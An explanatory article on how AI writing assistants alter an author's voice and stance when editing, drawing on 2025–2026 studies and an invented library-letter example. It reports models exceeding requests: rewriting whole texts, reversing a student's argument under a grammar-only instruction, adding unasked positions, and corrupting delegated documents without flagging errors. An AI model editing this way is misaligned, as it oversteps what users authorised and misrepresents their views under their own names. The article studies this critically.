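# How AI writing assistants should treat an author's voice, stance and ownership when editing

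## What an assistant does when it edits a text

AI writing assistants are programs that correct, revise or produce text at a person's request. Most now run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a button in a word processor, or suggestions that appear as they type. They then send or publish the result under their own names. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 17% of Americans used AI to write at least weekly in 2026, up from 12% in August 2025.

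In a breakdown of ChatGPT messages from 2025, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classed about two-thirds of writing requests as editing, translating, summarising or otherwise reworking existing material. Anyone who edits has to decide what to leave alone. That is easy with a misspelling but harder with a writer's turns of phrase, doubts and opinions, because an assistant could either preserve them, as an editor preserves a quotation, or try to improve them.

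### The library letter

Take an invented example, a draft letter from a parent about a library closure:

> I don't think the council should close the Mill Road library. My kids learnt to read there, and as far as I can tell the sums don't add up. The saving is probably small, and their going to lose more than that in goodwill.

One assistant changes "their" to "they're" and nothing else. Call the result the corrected letter. Another returns this, the polished letter:

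> While the council faces real budgetary pressures, the proposed closure of the Mill Road library deserves careful reconsideration. It plays a vital role in children's literacy, and the projected savings are minimal compared with the loss of public goodwill.

The polished letter is more formal and has no errors, but its position is weaker. The parent opposed the closure, whereas a council could grant "careful reconsideration" and still close the library. The assistant also added an opening concession about budgets that the parent never made. Yet it made the claim about money firmer by changing "probably small" to "minimal" and cutting "as far as I can tell". It removed every "I" and replaced the two children who learnt to read on Mill Road with "children's literacy", a general claim without the testimony that supported it.

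Describing these changes takes four terms more precise than "tone", because a single edit made the writer sound both less opposed and more certain. Voice is the recurring choices of word, rhythm, register and self-reference that make a text sound like its author. In this text, those include "kids", "sums", the contractions and "I". Stance is the position a text takes on its question, whether for, against or undecided, and how far that position goes. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, and its opposite, a booster such as "clearly", strengthens that commitment. Psychological ownership is the writer's feeling that a text is theirs, and a person can have it without legal authorship, or legal authorship without it.

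### What each request appears to authorise

Whether the polished letter is a good edit depends partly on what the parent asked for. The scope of a request is the set of changes it allows, and common requests differ widely in scope.

| Request | What it appears to authorise | In the library letter |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread | Correcting clear errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation | "Their" becomes "they're" |
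| Copyedit | Corrections, consistency and smoother phrasing, with the meaning unchanged | The long second sentence might become two |
| Improve | Whatever makes the text better, by a standard the writer has not named | Almost anything, including the polished letter |
| Rewrite or reword | New wording throughout, with the same meaning | A different letter that still opposes closure and still doubts the sums |
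| Draft from notes | Choosing all the wording and the links between points | The parent supplies "against closure, kids read there, small saving" |
| Autocomplete | Offering the next words, which the writer accepts or ignores | After "I don't think the council should", the program offers "rush this decision" |

Of the kinds of editing, proofreading has the clearest limits. Researchers who build automatic grammar correctors distinguish minimal editing from fluency editing. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines minimal editing as correcting only what is clearly wrong. Fluency editing also makes sentences read more naturally. The standard tests for minimal editing give more weight to precision (the share of the program's changes that are right) than to recall (the share of errors it finds), on the view that a wrong change does more harm than a missed mistake.

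Copyediting is looser. *CoWriter* (2026), a study of co-writing with language models, describes it as a final pass for grammar, spelling, phrasing and consistency "without changing meaning". *Making the Write Connections* (2025) similarly distinguishes copyediting, which makes surface changes, from structural revision, which may change what a text means. This distinction is harder to apply to an actual text. An editor who cuts "as far as I can tell" may be removing padding or the parent's admission of how little they know about the council's accounts.

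Writers often don't specify how much they want an assistant to change. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) groups students' requests to refine, polish or proofread in a single category, though a professional editor might price these tasks differently. Other students asked for a change of style, a shorter text or simply a better one, and those who wanted an evaluation seldom named the qualities they wanted judged. An assistant told only to "improve" a text has to choose the standard itself. If it chooses formal prose, it will treat "kids" and "I don't think" as faults.

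The verb in the request doesn't settle the matter either. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' ChatGPT messages, defines *rewording* as recasting a passage in another register, tone or length while keeping its meaning. But one student in that collection asked ChatGPT to "reword this" and, in the same message, to add what a sum of $11,000 had paid for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers "Rewrite this clause to make the indemnification mutual" as a sample request for Claude in Microsoft Word. The user in that example asks for a specific change of legal substance, but the parent who types "rewrite this" under a letter about a library hasn't asked for any change of substance.

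Writers hand over the most to an assistant when it drafts from their notes, and one study measured how much difference that makes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a full paragraph on each. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the writer could edit that paragraph. Other people read both paragraphs without knowing which was which, and judged the writer. The researchers looked for distortion, meaning a systematic difference that AI assistance causes in how readers perceive a writer.

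The researchers found that readers' impressions shifted at every level of input. Across 20 scales running from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and barely less, 10.2, when it had the bullet points. When the model had the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite", even though "rewrite" sounds as if it permits more change. This suggests that the everyday meaning of a request is a poor guide to how much an edit will change readers' impressions. Some of the shift is presumably what the writers wanted, since the scales include clarity and informativeness.

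Autocomplete doesn't change any words already on the page, so by that measure it is the least intrusive form of help. But it acts earlier than the other forms, when the writer may still be deciding what to say.

### Editing by writing the text again

A human copyeditor works directly on the author's copy, deleting a word or adding a comma and leaving the rest as it was. By professional custom, the editor raises a doubtful point with the author in a query, which is a question or comment, instead of changing the text silently.

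A chat model usually edits a text by writing the whole thing again. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to what is likely to follow the instruction, the draft and its own output so far. If the parent asks it to fix "their", it writes out a whole new letter, and the sentence about the children stays the same only if the model reproduces it word for word. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, calculated that in three collections of edits to short documents and computer code, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct output belonged to stretches that a program could have copied straight from the input. Generating them again wastes time and leaves the model "free to drift" on words that should not have changed.

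The longer a text is, the more likely a model is to change a word by mistake. The library letter has 44 words, and a proofread should leave 43 of them unchanged. Suppose a model copies each word correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the rest. The chance that all 43 come back intact is 0.999⁴³, or about 96%. For a thousand-word essay, it is 37%. Real errors are not independent, because a model that has changed one word will often adjust the next to fit, and current models can usually copy a passage exactly when told to. The larger problem is that models often do not treat a draft as text to copy. Models given a plain instruction to correct grammar routinely mix necessary fixes with matters of taste, according to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026).

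Sometimes an assistant's changes go well beyond taste. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Their five instructions, modelled on how people in a separate experiment had used an assistant, were to improve the essay generally, make only necessary edits, fix grammar without changing content, complete the essay, or expand it. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku reversed the premise, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about putting the cars into use efficiently. The models had also been given an expert's comments on each draft, which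 may explain the added condition but hardly explain the reversed premise. This is a single example that the researchers picked out, and the models are no longer current, but it shows that asking an assistant to fix only the grammar does not guarantee that it will leave the argument unchanged.

Programmers also complain that models edit too much. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so that they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, often fixed the bug but also rewrote a lot of other code. Telling the models to preserve the original reduced the average amount of unnecessary rewriting by about a third, and slightly more of the repairs worked. Instructions can therefore prevent some over-editing, at least in code, where a test can confirm that the repair succeeded.

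A model that edits a draft in place, rather than regenerating it, is not necessarily better at leaving correct text alone. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) describes a small model that moves a cursor through the draft, inserting and deleting, so it doesn't have to output the text it leaves unchanged. Diab compared it with a model of the same size, trained on the same examples, that rewrote the whole text. The cursor model did better on a general editing test, which compares a program's additions, deletions and retained words with those in reference edits, but the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. Both models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the result may not carry over to them.

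Damage accumulates over long editing jobs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated extended editing work in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. By the end, even the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Giving the models tools did not help. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them, which makes them hard for a document's owner to catch.

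The interface strongly affects which of an assistant's changes a writer can catch. In October 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* described an editing window for ChatGPT in which the model was trained to make targeted edits when the user selected a passage and otherwise to favour rewrites. Anthropic's Word tool has a mode that shows Claude's edits as tracked changes, much like a copyeditor's marks, with the old text as a deletion and the new as an insertion, so the user can review each one. This helps less when the edit is large. Tracked changes between the draft and the polished letter would show nearly everything struck out, and the parent would still have to work out that the opposition had softened. An ordinary chat window doesn't mark changes. Röttger and colleagues asked their writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers changed it only 23% of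 the time. Many may have been content with it, but the figure gives little reason to rely on the writer's final read as a safeguard.

### Embeddings and effect size

Many experiments on editing use embeddings to measure how much a text has changed. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Researchers can also represent an edit as an arrow from the draft's embedding to the revision's, with its length showing the amount of change and its direction the kind. Abdulhai and colleagues drew these arrows for their 86 essays after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions for plotting. The students' own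 revisions produced short arrows pointing in many directions, while the models' edits produced longer arrows that were roughly parallel.

Embeddings mix topic, style and position, so you can't tell from a long arrow which of them changed. A short arrow can also be misleading, because deleting "don't" from the first sentence of the library letter would reverse its stance but might well move the embedding less than the polished rewrite does.

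Effect size measures how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between people or texts. This matters because a study with thousands of readers can detect a gap too small for anyone to care about. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, on a scale where the standard deviation was 24.1 for unassisted paragraphs and 20.5 for assisted ones. Dividing 7.8 by a value between the two gives a *d* of roughly 0.35. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a third of the unassisted paragraphs seemed more confident than the average assisted one.

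## Voice, and what editing by language models does to it

Voice means the recurring choices that make a text sound like its author. A habit counts only if it appears more than once, within a text or across several, and only if the writer had a real alternative. If the parent had opened the library letter with "Dear Councillor", that would be no evidence of their voice, since most letters to councillors open that way. "Kids" is some evidence, because plenty of parents would have written "children".

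Linguists make similar distinctions. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) takes its definition of style from David Crystal and Derek Davy, who describe it as "a selection of language habits" that marks out an individual. It also cites Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, who separate individual style from register, which varies with the situation, and from genre, which varies with the format. Most people write more formally to a council than to a sister, which is a difference in register. Formality is part of a writer's voice only if they are habitually more or less formal than others would be in the same situation.

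An error is a form the writer didn't intend and would change if someone pointed it out. "Their going to lose more" is almost certainly one. An assistant with a single draft can only guess whether the writer would change a form, and it can't check whether the form recurs in the writer's other texts.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the parent had written "we was there every Saturday". "We was" is standard in many English dialects, so a speaker who uses it is following a rule, not making an error. Other people use it too, but a text can sound like its author partly because it reflects where the author comes from. When Baumler and colleagues asked people to make a model's draft sound like themselves, some changed American spellings to British ones or added religious language, and one inserted wording from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Millions of people share those habits, so a definition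 of voice that included only personal quirks would leave out much of what these writers put back.

Deliberate repetition is easier to classify but easy to damage. For example, a parent might write, "They closed the pool. They closed the youth club. Now they want to close the library." An assistant that prefers variety might change this to "After shutting the pool and the youth club, the council now proposes to close the library", which keeps the facts but loses the mounting grievance. Three parallel sentences are unlikely to be an accident, so the repetition counts as a choice of rhythm even if the parent uses it only once.

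Second-language writing shows that a phrase can be recognisably the author's without being part of the voice an assistant should preserve. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the author of a single unsigned text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named one reviewer of a scientific paper, partly because the review combined British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax". Such traces make a text sound like its author, but the author may not have chosen them. A Spanish speaker who writes "I am agree" would probably welcome "I agree". If the same person writes that news of the closure fell on them like a bucket of cold water, they are using a common Spanish image that also works in English. Replacing it with "came as a shock" would remove the writer's choice of image without correcting an error.

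The hardest case is a run-on sentence in a letter written in grief. One participant in the study by Baumler and colleagues wrote a eulogy that began "My brother was everything to me he was a mentor". The participant invented the details, as instructed, but the sentence is typical of how people write about a death. A teacher would mark the missing full stop, though it may make the writer sound unable to pause. The writer may not have planned that effect but might want to keep it once someone points it out. The same eulogy has "could of" for "could have". An editor can fix that, since the writer would almost certainly want it corrected, and ask about the run-on.

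### What counting features misses

In literary criticism, voice usually means the impression of a particular person speaking, with a background, a temperament and a sense of their audience. Stylometry defines voice more narrowly, because it measures style by countable features. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) acknowledges that literary theory treats voice as a mixture of identity and social location, but for practical purposes measures it as variation in a set of counts.

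Many of those counts involve function words such as "the", "of" and "because". These words are useful because they appear in every text, whatever its topic, and writers barely notice how often they use each one. But a count doesn't show what a feature is doing. The "I" in "I enclose the form" counts the same as the "I" in "I held his hand". Counts also separate style from subject. When Fable 5.2 recognised a new short story by Joyce Carol Oates, the deciding factor in its explanation was the combination of her fragmentary sentences and the kind of menace they described.

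Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tried to tell AI-edited texts from human ones using 14 counted features. Given one text of each kind, their classifier would pick the edited one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural detector that read the full text would pick it 97% of the time. This suggests that editing leaves regular traces that the 14 features don't capture, though nobody has shown that readers would call these traces voice.

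Automatic measures can also count typing mistakes as part of a person's voice. One of Baumler and colleagues' participants put no space after any of the six commas in their unaided writing. When this person added two lines to a model's draft, with the same missing spaces and a typo, the draft's measured similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With the spaces and typo corrected, it was 0.70. A program optimized for this score would learn to reproduce people's typing mistakes.

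### Three hundred stories, rewritten nine times each

The most detailed measurements of what rewriting does to voice come from van Nuenen, who used 300 first-person stories averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was simply to rewrite it, and the third, the voice-preserving prompt, was to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

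Van Nuenen compared each story with its own rewrites on 13 markers. Under the plain "improve" prompt, all 13 moved in the same direction for all three models. The main changes, averaged across the models, were these:

| Marker | Change | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Function words, as a share of all words | −8% | −1.13 |
| Lexical diversity (how long a text runs before its words repeat much) | +53% | +1.59 |
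| Average word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |

The effect sizes don't form a strict ranking, because van Nuenen divided the average change by the spread of the individual changes for contractions, pronouns and emotion words, but by the spread of the texts themselves for the other markers. The percentages can also mislead. Dashes more than quadrupled, but from a very low base. Only 26% of the original stories contained at least one, compared with 72% of the rewrites. First-person pronouns fell by 9%, which would take about two out of a story that had twenty. Abdulhai and colleagues also found a fall in first-person pronouns in student essays.

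Small changes can alter how a sentence sounds. In an account of a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". It also split the writer's run-on sentences into orderly ones, each with its reason. Nothing in the new version is false, but the writer now sounds composed.

The drop in contractions varied by kind of story. Contractions fell steeply in the oral histories (*d* = −1.15), about half as much in the Reddit posts, and hardly at all in the written recollections, where GPT-5.4 added some. The models seem to have moved texts towards a particular level of formality, so texts already near that level changed less. A parent who writes the way they talk would therefore lose more of their voice than one who writes formally.

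Van Nuenen then tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its source by style alone. The program described every text by its average word length and by statistics on short sequences of letters, then picked the nearest of the 300 originals. It found the right one for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. A version based on words gave much the same result. These results suggest that the measurable style of the originals had mostly gone, though any human reader could still match the stories easily from their events. The results would mean more if the study had also run the program on stories improved by a human editor.

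The rewrites also made narrators sound more as if they were looking back on events. Clauses about doing or perceiving things became rarer (*d* = −0.31), as did constructions such as "I walked" and "I saw" (−0.29), while phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" and "I now realize", became more common (+0.49). Words like "because" declined (−0.47), and abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" increased (+0.58). These effects are mostly small to medium, but they all move the narrator from describing what happened and working out why to having already drawn the lesson. In a story about a bereavement or a diagnosis, that could substantially change what the writer says about themselves.

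### Why asking for the author's voice helped only partly

The voice-preserving prompt reduced the average size of the effects by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Dropping the word "improve" didn't reduce them, as the average was 1.16 under the plain instruction to rewrite.

Some effects shrank much more than others. The effects on emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%. Contractions returned almost to their original level on average, with GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly exceeding it. But the effects on first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only about 10% to 15%, and lexical diversity still rose by 35%. The shift away from narrated events nearly disappeared, while the hindsight phrases and the loss of "because" largely remained.

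Van Nuenen's tentative explanation is that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. That fits the results for emotion words and pronouns, but it fits contractions badly, because models remove those and the prompt restored them. Another possibility is that a model can easily change features that people associate with an informal voice, while some other changes are by-products of rephrasing. If a model merges "I got up and I went to the window" into "I got up and went to the window", an "I" disappears even though nobody meant to make the text less personal. To avoid that, the model would have to leave the sentence alone, but the prompt still told it to improve the story. Both explanations are untested.

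"Voice" is also an ambiguous instruction. In one story, the narrator had become worried about a stranger online. Under the voice-preserving prompt, Claude wrote that something inside the narrator had shifted, and added a deep and almost instinctive need to see other people doing well. It seems to have taken "voice" to mean expressive writing. Claude's rewrites also resembled one another more under this prompt than under the plain one. The other two models showed this effect much less, if at all.

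The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-5.4 had an average effect of 0.60 with the plain "improve" prompt, lower than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) with the prompt to preserve the voice. All three prompts asked for some kind of rewrite, so the study doesn't show what the same models would have done if asked only to correct mistakes, or if given a specific list of things to leave alone.

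### Other kinds of text, and newer models

Edits to other kinds of text don't always have the effects van Nuenen found. Shan and colleagues had three open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) make more than 273,000 edits to encyclopaedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts and Reddit posts, using 31 prompts that ranged from fixing grammar to changing tone. Lexical diversity rose only slightly (*d* = +0.24), and the share of function words rose, whereas it fell in van Nuenen's stories. On the counted features, the edited texts stayed much closer to their human originals than to text models wrote from scratch.

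*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that when models improved 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology, the words got longer, as in van Nuenen's stories, but the vocabulary became less varied. In a small pilot, readers found the improved passages easier to understand and more exciting. Someone editing a paper may be glad of that, even if they lose some of their voice.

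These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so it's hard to say which difference explains their conflicting results. The starting text probably matters, because editing could bring a chatty story and an encyclopaedia article closer to the same middle style by making a given feature more common in one and less common in the other. The evidence supports a pull towards some standard kind of prose, but not a fixed list of features that editing always adds or removes.

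The style that language models impose when they edit changes from version to version. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. A detector trained on one version's rewrites typically identified 99.9% of that version's rewrites, so each version left a consistent trace. But a detector trained on rewrites by OpenAI's earlier models identified only 26.6% of those by GPT-5, and one trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models identified only 3.8% of those by its newer Muse-Glimmer. Detection fell most where the vocabulary of the rewrites had changed most. A writer who has learned to spot and undo one model's habits may have to start again with the next.

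Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since van Nuenen's experiment, and the closest test of those models measures something slightly different. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 reword Reddit comments to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified who wrote 16.8% of the original comments and 10.4% of the reworded ones. This doesn't contradict the near-chance matching in van Nuenen's study, because Opus could use what people wrote about as well as how they wrote it. But it shows that a text can still identify its author after losing much of its measurable style. How the newest models treat voice in an ordinary edit remains an open question.

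### When the writer edits the model's draft

Some people instead let a model write the draft and then change it until it sounds like them, which researchers call post-editing. Baumler and colleagues tested this on writing where people care about sounding like themselves: thank-you and apology letters, condolences, wedding vows, speeches and eulogies. Each of the 81 people in the final analysis chose six tasks from a list of eight. They wrote two unaided. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to match their own style.

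To compare styles, the researchers used embeddings from a model other researchers trained to place texts by the same author close together. They first tested it on this kind of writing and found it an imperfect but useful measure of individual style. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, it picked out that person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, where chance would give about 1%.

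Post-editing moved the drafts in the right direction. Where participants rated personal style as very important, the average similarity to their own unaided writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, and the similarity to model-written text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The edits were personal as well. They brought a text closer to its editor's own writing than to other people's, which wouldn't happen if participants had only been making the drafts sound generally more human. But the remaining gap was large. The finished texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own, with an effect size of 1.43. (The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.)

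The participants, however, rated their post-edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as the ones they had written alone (*g* = 0.01). Across the post-edited tasks, their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose post-editing, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

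One explanation is that people fix what they notice. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and participants removed nearly a quarter of the long dashes, a well-known sign of AI writing. They mostly left words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the drafts and almost absent from their own writing. Voice-preserving prompts similarly restored contractions well but hardly restored less conspicuous features.

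The other explanation is that the measurements track things that don't matter to the writer. In the University of Maryland article *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (UMIACS, 2026), Baumler warns researchers against implying that a model knows what people sound like better than they do. That seems right about the writer's satisfaction, but it applies less to the letter's recipient, who may know the writer's voice well and wasn't part of the study.

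Several features of the design could have affected the gap. Participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks from the ones they post-edited, so the comparison may have missed some real similarity. They were also told that a bonus depended on keeping their style consistent, which gave them a reason to rate the edited texts generously, although everyone received it. Finally, participants were not going to send the letters. Someone apologising to a real friend might edit more heavily, or might be more easily satisfied with a draft that spares them from writing the difficult part.

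### Where the pull towards polished prose comes from

The best-known explanation is training on human preferences. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show raters (people or other models) pairs of responses to the same request and record which one they prefer. The developers then train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones, often with the help of a reward model, a second program that predicts what raters would choose. A turn of phrase that appears slightly more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones will become more common.

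Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, traced this process for one phrase. "Rather than" was seven times as frequent in their sample of 2026 papers on language technology as in papers from 2019, and even more frequent in papers that GPT models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. Raters in public preference data and publicly available reward models both favoured the phrase. The researchers conjecture that comparing responses in pairs rewards the phrase for making a single answer look careful, and that nobody in the process sees how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper.

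Voice could suffer in a similar way. A rater who compares two edits of a stranger's letter can say which one reads better, but hasn't read the stranger's other letters and so can't easily say which sounds more like them. This argument is plausible and has indirect support. Other work that Zamaraeva and colleagues review shows that raters reward length, lists and bold text, so preference training clearly can amplify surface features. But their own study covers one construction in papers written from scratch, and it doesn't show that preferences cause a model to cut contractions or pronouns when it edits.

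A second explanation, that models trained to predict enormous amounts of text drift towards typical wording, fits the evidence only partly. Van Nuenen measured each text's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to GPT-2, a small and much older model. Compared with the originals, perplexity was 23% lower in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 9% lower in Claude's and 4.5% lower in Gemini's. If this drift were the main cause, GPT-5.4 should have changed style the most and Gemini the least, but the order was the reverse.

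Models also differ more than their common tendency towards typical prose would suggest. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) counted contractions in texts that models had written about health misinformation. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,240. The models were generating these texts, not editing them, but the 25-fold difference suggests that developers' training decisions strongly influence how formal a model is, whether or not they intend it. The abrupt changes in vocabulary that Nakajima and Mizuno found between model generations suggest the same.

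Part of the pull may not be specific to AI. Teachers, style guides and human editors also tend to discourage repetition, contractions and run-on sentences, so a model asked to improve a story may be making the same changes many people would. Because no human editor worked on the same 300 stories, van Nuenen's figures can't show how much of the change is peculiar to models. Van Nuenen also notes that the figures can't separate the effects of a model's original training from those of later tuning or default settings. Researchers could partly separate these effects by having one model edit the same drafts at successive stages of its training.

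## Stance, and how editing changes the position a text takes

An assistant could keep every "kids" and every "I" in the library letter and still weaken the parent's request to a delay. The letter would sound like its author but argue for something else. Stance therefore needs a more precise definition and its own measurements.

Researchers in stance detection build programs that sort texts by the side they take. According to *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), these programs try to identify the author's attitude towards a specific target. The target matters because one text can take positions on several. The parent opposes the closure and also doubts the council's arithmetic, and an edit could change either position without changing the other.

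A position on a single target has three parts. Direction is whether the text is for the target, against it or neither. Extremity is how far the text goes. If readers rate a text's support for a proposal from 0 to 100, its extremity is the rating's distance from 50, so scores of 10 and 90 are equally extreme. The conclusion is the belief or action the text recommends. "Keep the library open" and "postpone the vote until spring" both oppose closing the library now, but their conclusions differ, because a council could postpone the vote and then close the library in April.

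Tone is different again. "Please, please don't close it" and "Closing it would be a disgrace" take the same position in different tones. Confidence, meaning how sure the writer seems, can also vary independently of position. "I suspect no council should ever close a library" is extreme but tentative, while "The council should definitely wait a month" is moderate but certain. (Van Nuenen uses "narrative stance" for something else: how narrators stand towards their own experience.)

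The polished library letter asks for less than the draft but sounds more certain about the money. These distinctions matter because a single score for how "strong" the letter is would hide these opposite changes.

### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues, who had models revise student essays about self-driving cars, also ran a trial with 100 native English speakers living in the United States. Each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly chose 55 of them to have access to a chat assistant, and the other 45 had none.

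Many of the 55 hardly used the assistant. Before analysing the results, the researchers divided them into light users, who ignored the assistant or asked it only for information and advice, and heavy users, who had it write much of the essay. They based this on the chat transcripts, the finished essays and the participants' own estimates. The published statistics imply that only about 26 were heavy users.

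GPT-4o then classed each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without an assistant. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, with effect sizes of roughly 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice, estimated from the test statistics. Even so, they were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone, and reported struggling about as much. Unlike these heavy users, Baumler and colleagues' participants, who edited a model's draft of a personal letter or speech, thought the result sounded like them.

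It's harder to say that the assistant caused the neutrality. People chose how heavily to use it, so the random assignment doesn't apply to this comparison. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let the assistant write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without help.

Two of the published conversations show how this could happen. One heavy user asked for ideas, received ten possible angles, and then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money to meet basic needs but that money alone can't bring happiness. The ten angles may have led the user to this middle position, or the user may have already held it. Another asked for an objective opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both, and finally a conclusion, but never told the model what they thought. The model didn't override a stated opinion in either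 conversation.

The trial also used only one question, "Does money lead to happiness?", which is easy to answer with "up to a point". A model classified the essays, and it may have counted some as neutral because of their even-handed phrasing when a human reader would have seen which side the writer took. The trial is good evidence that essays written largely by a model often end up without a clear side, but weak evidence that an assistant will neutralise a position the writer has already expressed.

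### Revising a draft that already takes a side

The 86 essays about self-driving cars are a better test of editing, because the students had already written their arguments down. The students revised their own drafts after reading an expert's comments, and GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts under the five instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars and often changed their conclusions. Their evidence is mainly examples and embeddings, and embeddings can't separate a change of position from a change of style.

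A grammar edit can reverse an author's stance with a small change. Claude Haiku swapped the perks and the cons on either side of "do not outweigh" in a student's premise and added a condition. The sentence still contained much the same ideas, but a student who had doubted that the cars were worth having now seemed to think they were, provided the country could introduce them well.

The comparison with human revision is less simple for another essay, because the author and GPT-5 mini both shifted its stance, but in opposite directions. The draft opened with a car accident that injured some friends, weighed the arguments, and ended with the author "wary" of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. The author's revision was more firmly opposed, with a new thesis that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the refusal to buy a car but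 added that the writer supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology, a policy position that wasn't in the draft. Under the grammar instruction, the same model kept both the wariness and the refusal, and the closing sentence it added about risks and uncertainties didn't change the side the essay took.

Authors therefore change their stance when they revise, sometimes more than a model does. They are entitled to, because they know how their own views have changed. The model had only the draft and the expert's comments, and it could not have inferred from them that this author would become more opposed.

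The expert's comments also make the grammar results look worse than an ordinary correction would. In one set of embeddings, the models' grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far when the models didn't have this advice about the argument. The average fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "minimal" condition is misleading for a different reason. According to the paper's appendix, its prompt asked the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which few people would understand as a request for minimal edits.

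Other evidence suggests that light editing usually preserves meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told models to polish claims from machine-learning papers while preserving their meaning. Human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed, which suggests that identifying such changes is partly a matter of judgement even for short factual statements. Nature Asia, summarising a larger study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, reports that 87% of rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. These scores suggest that the general content survived, but a text with one reversed premise might well score above 0.95 too.

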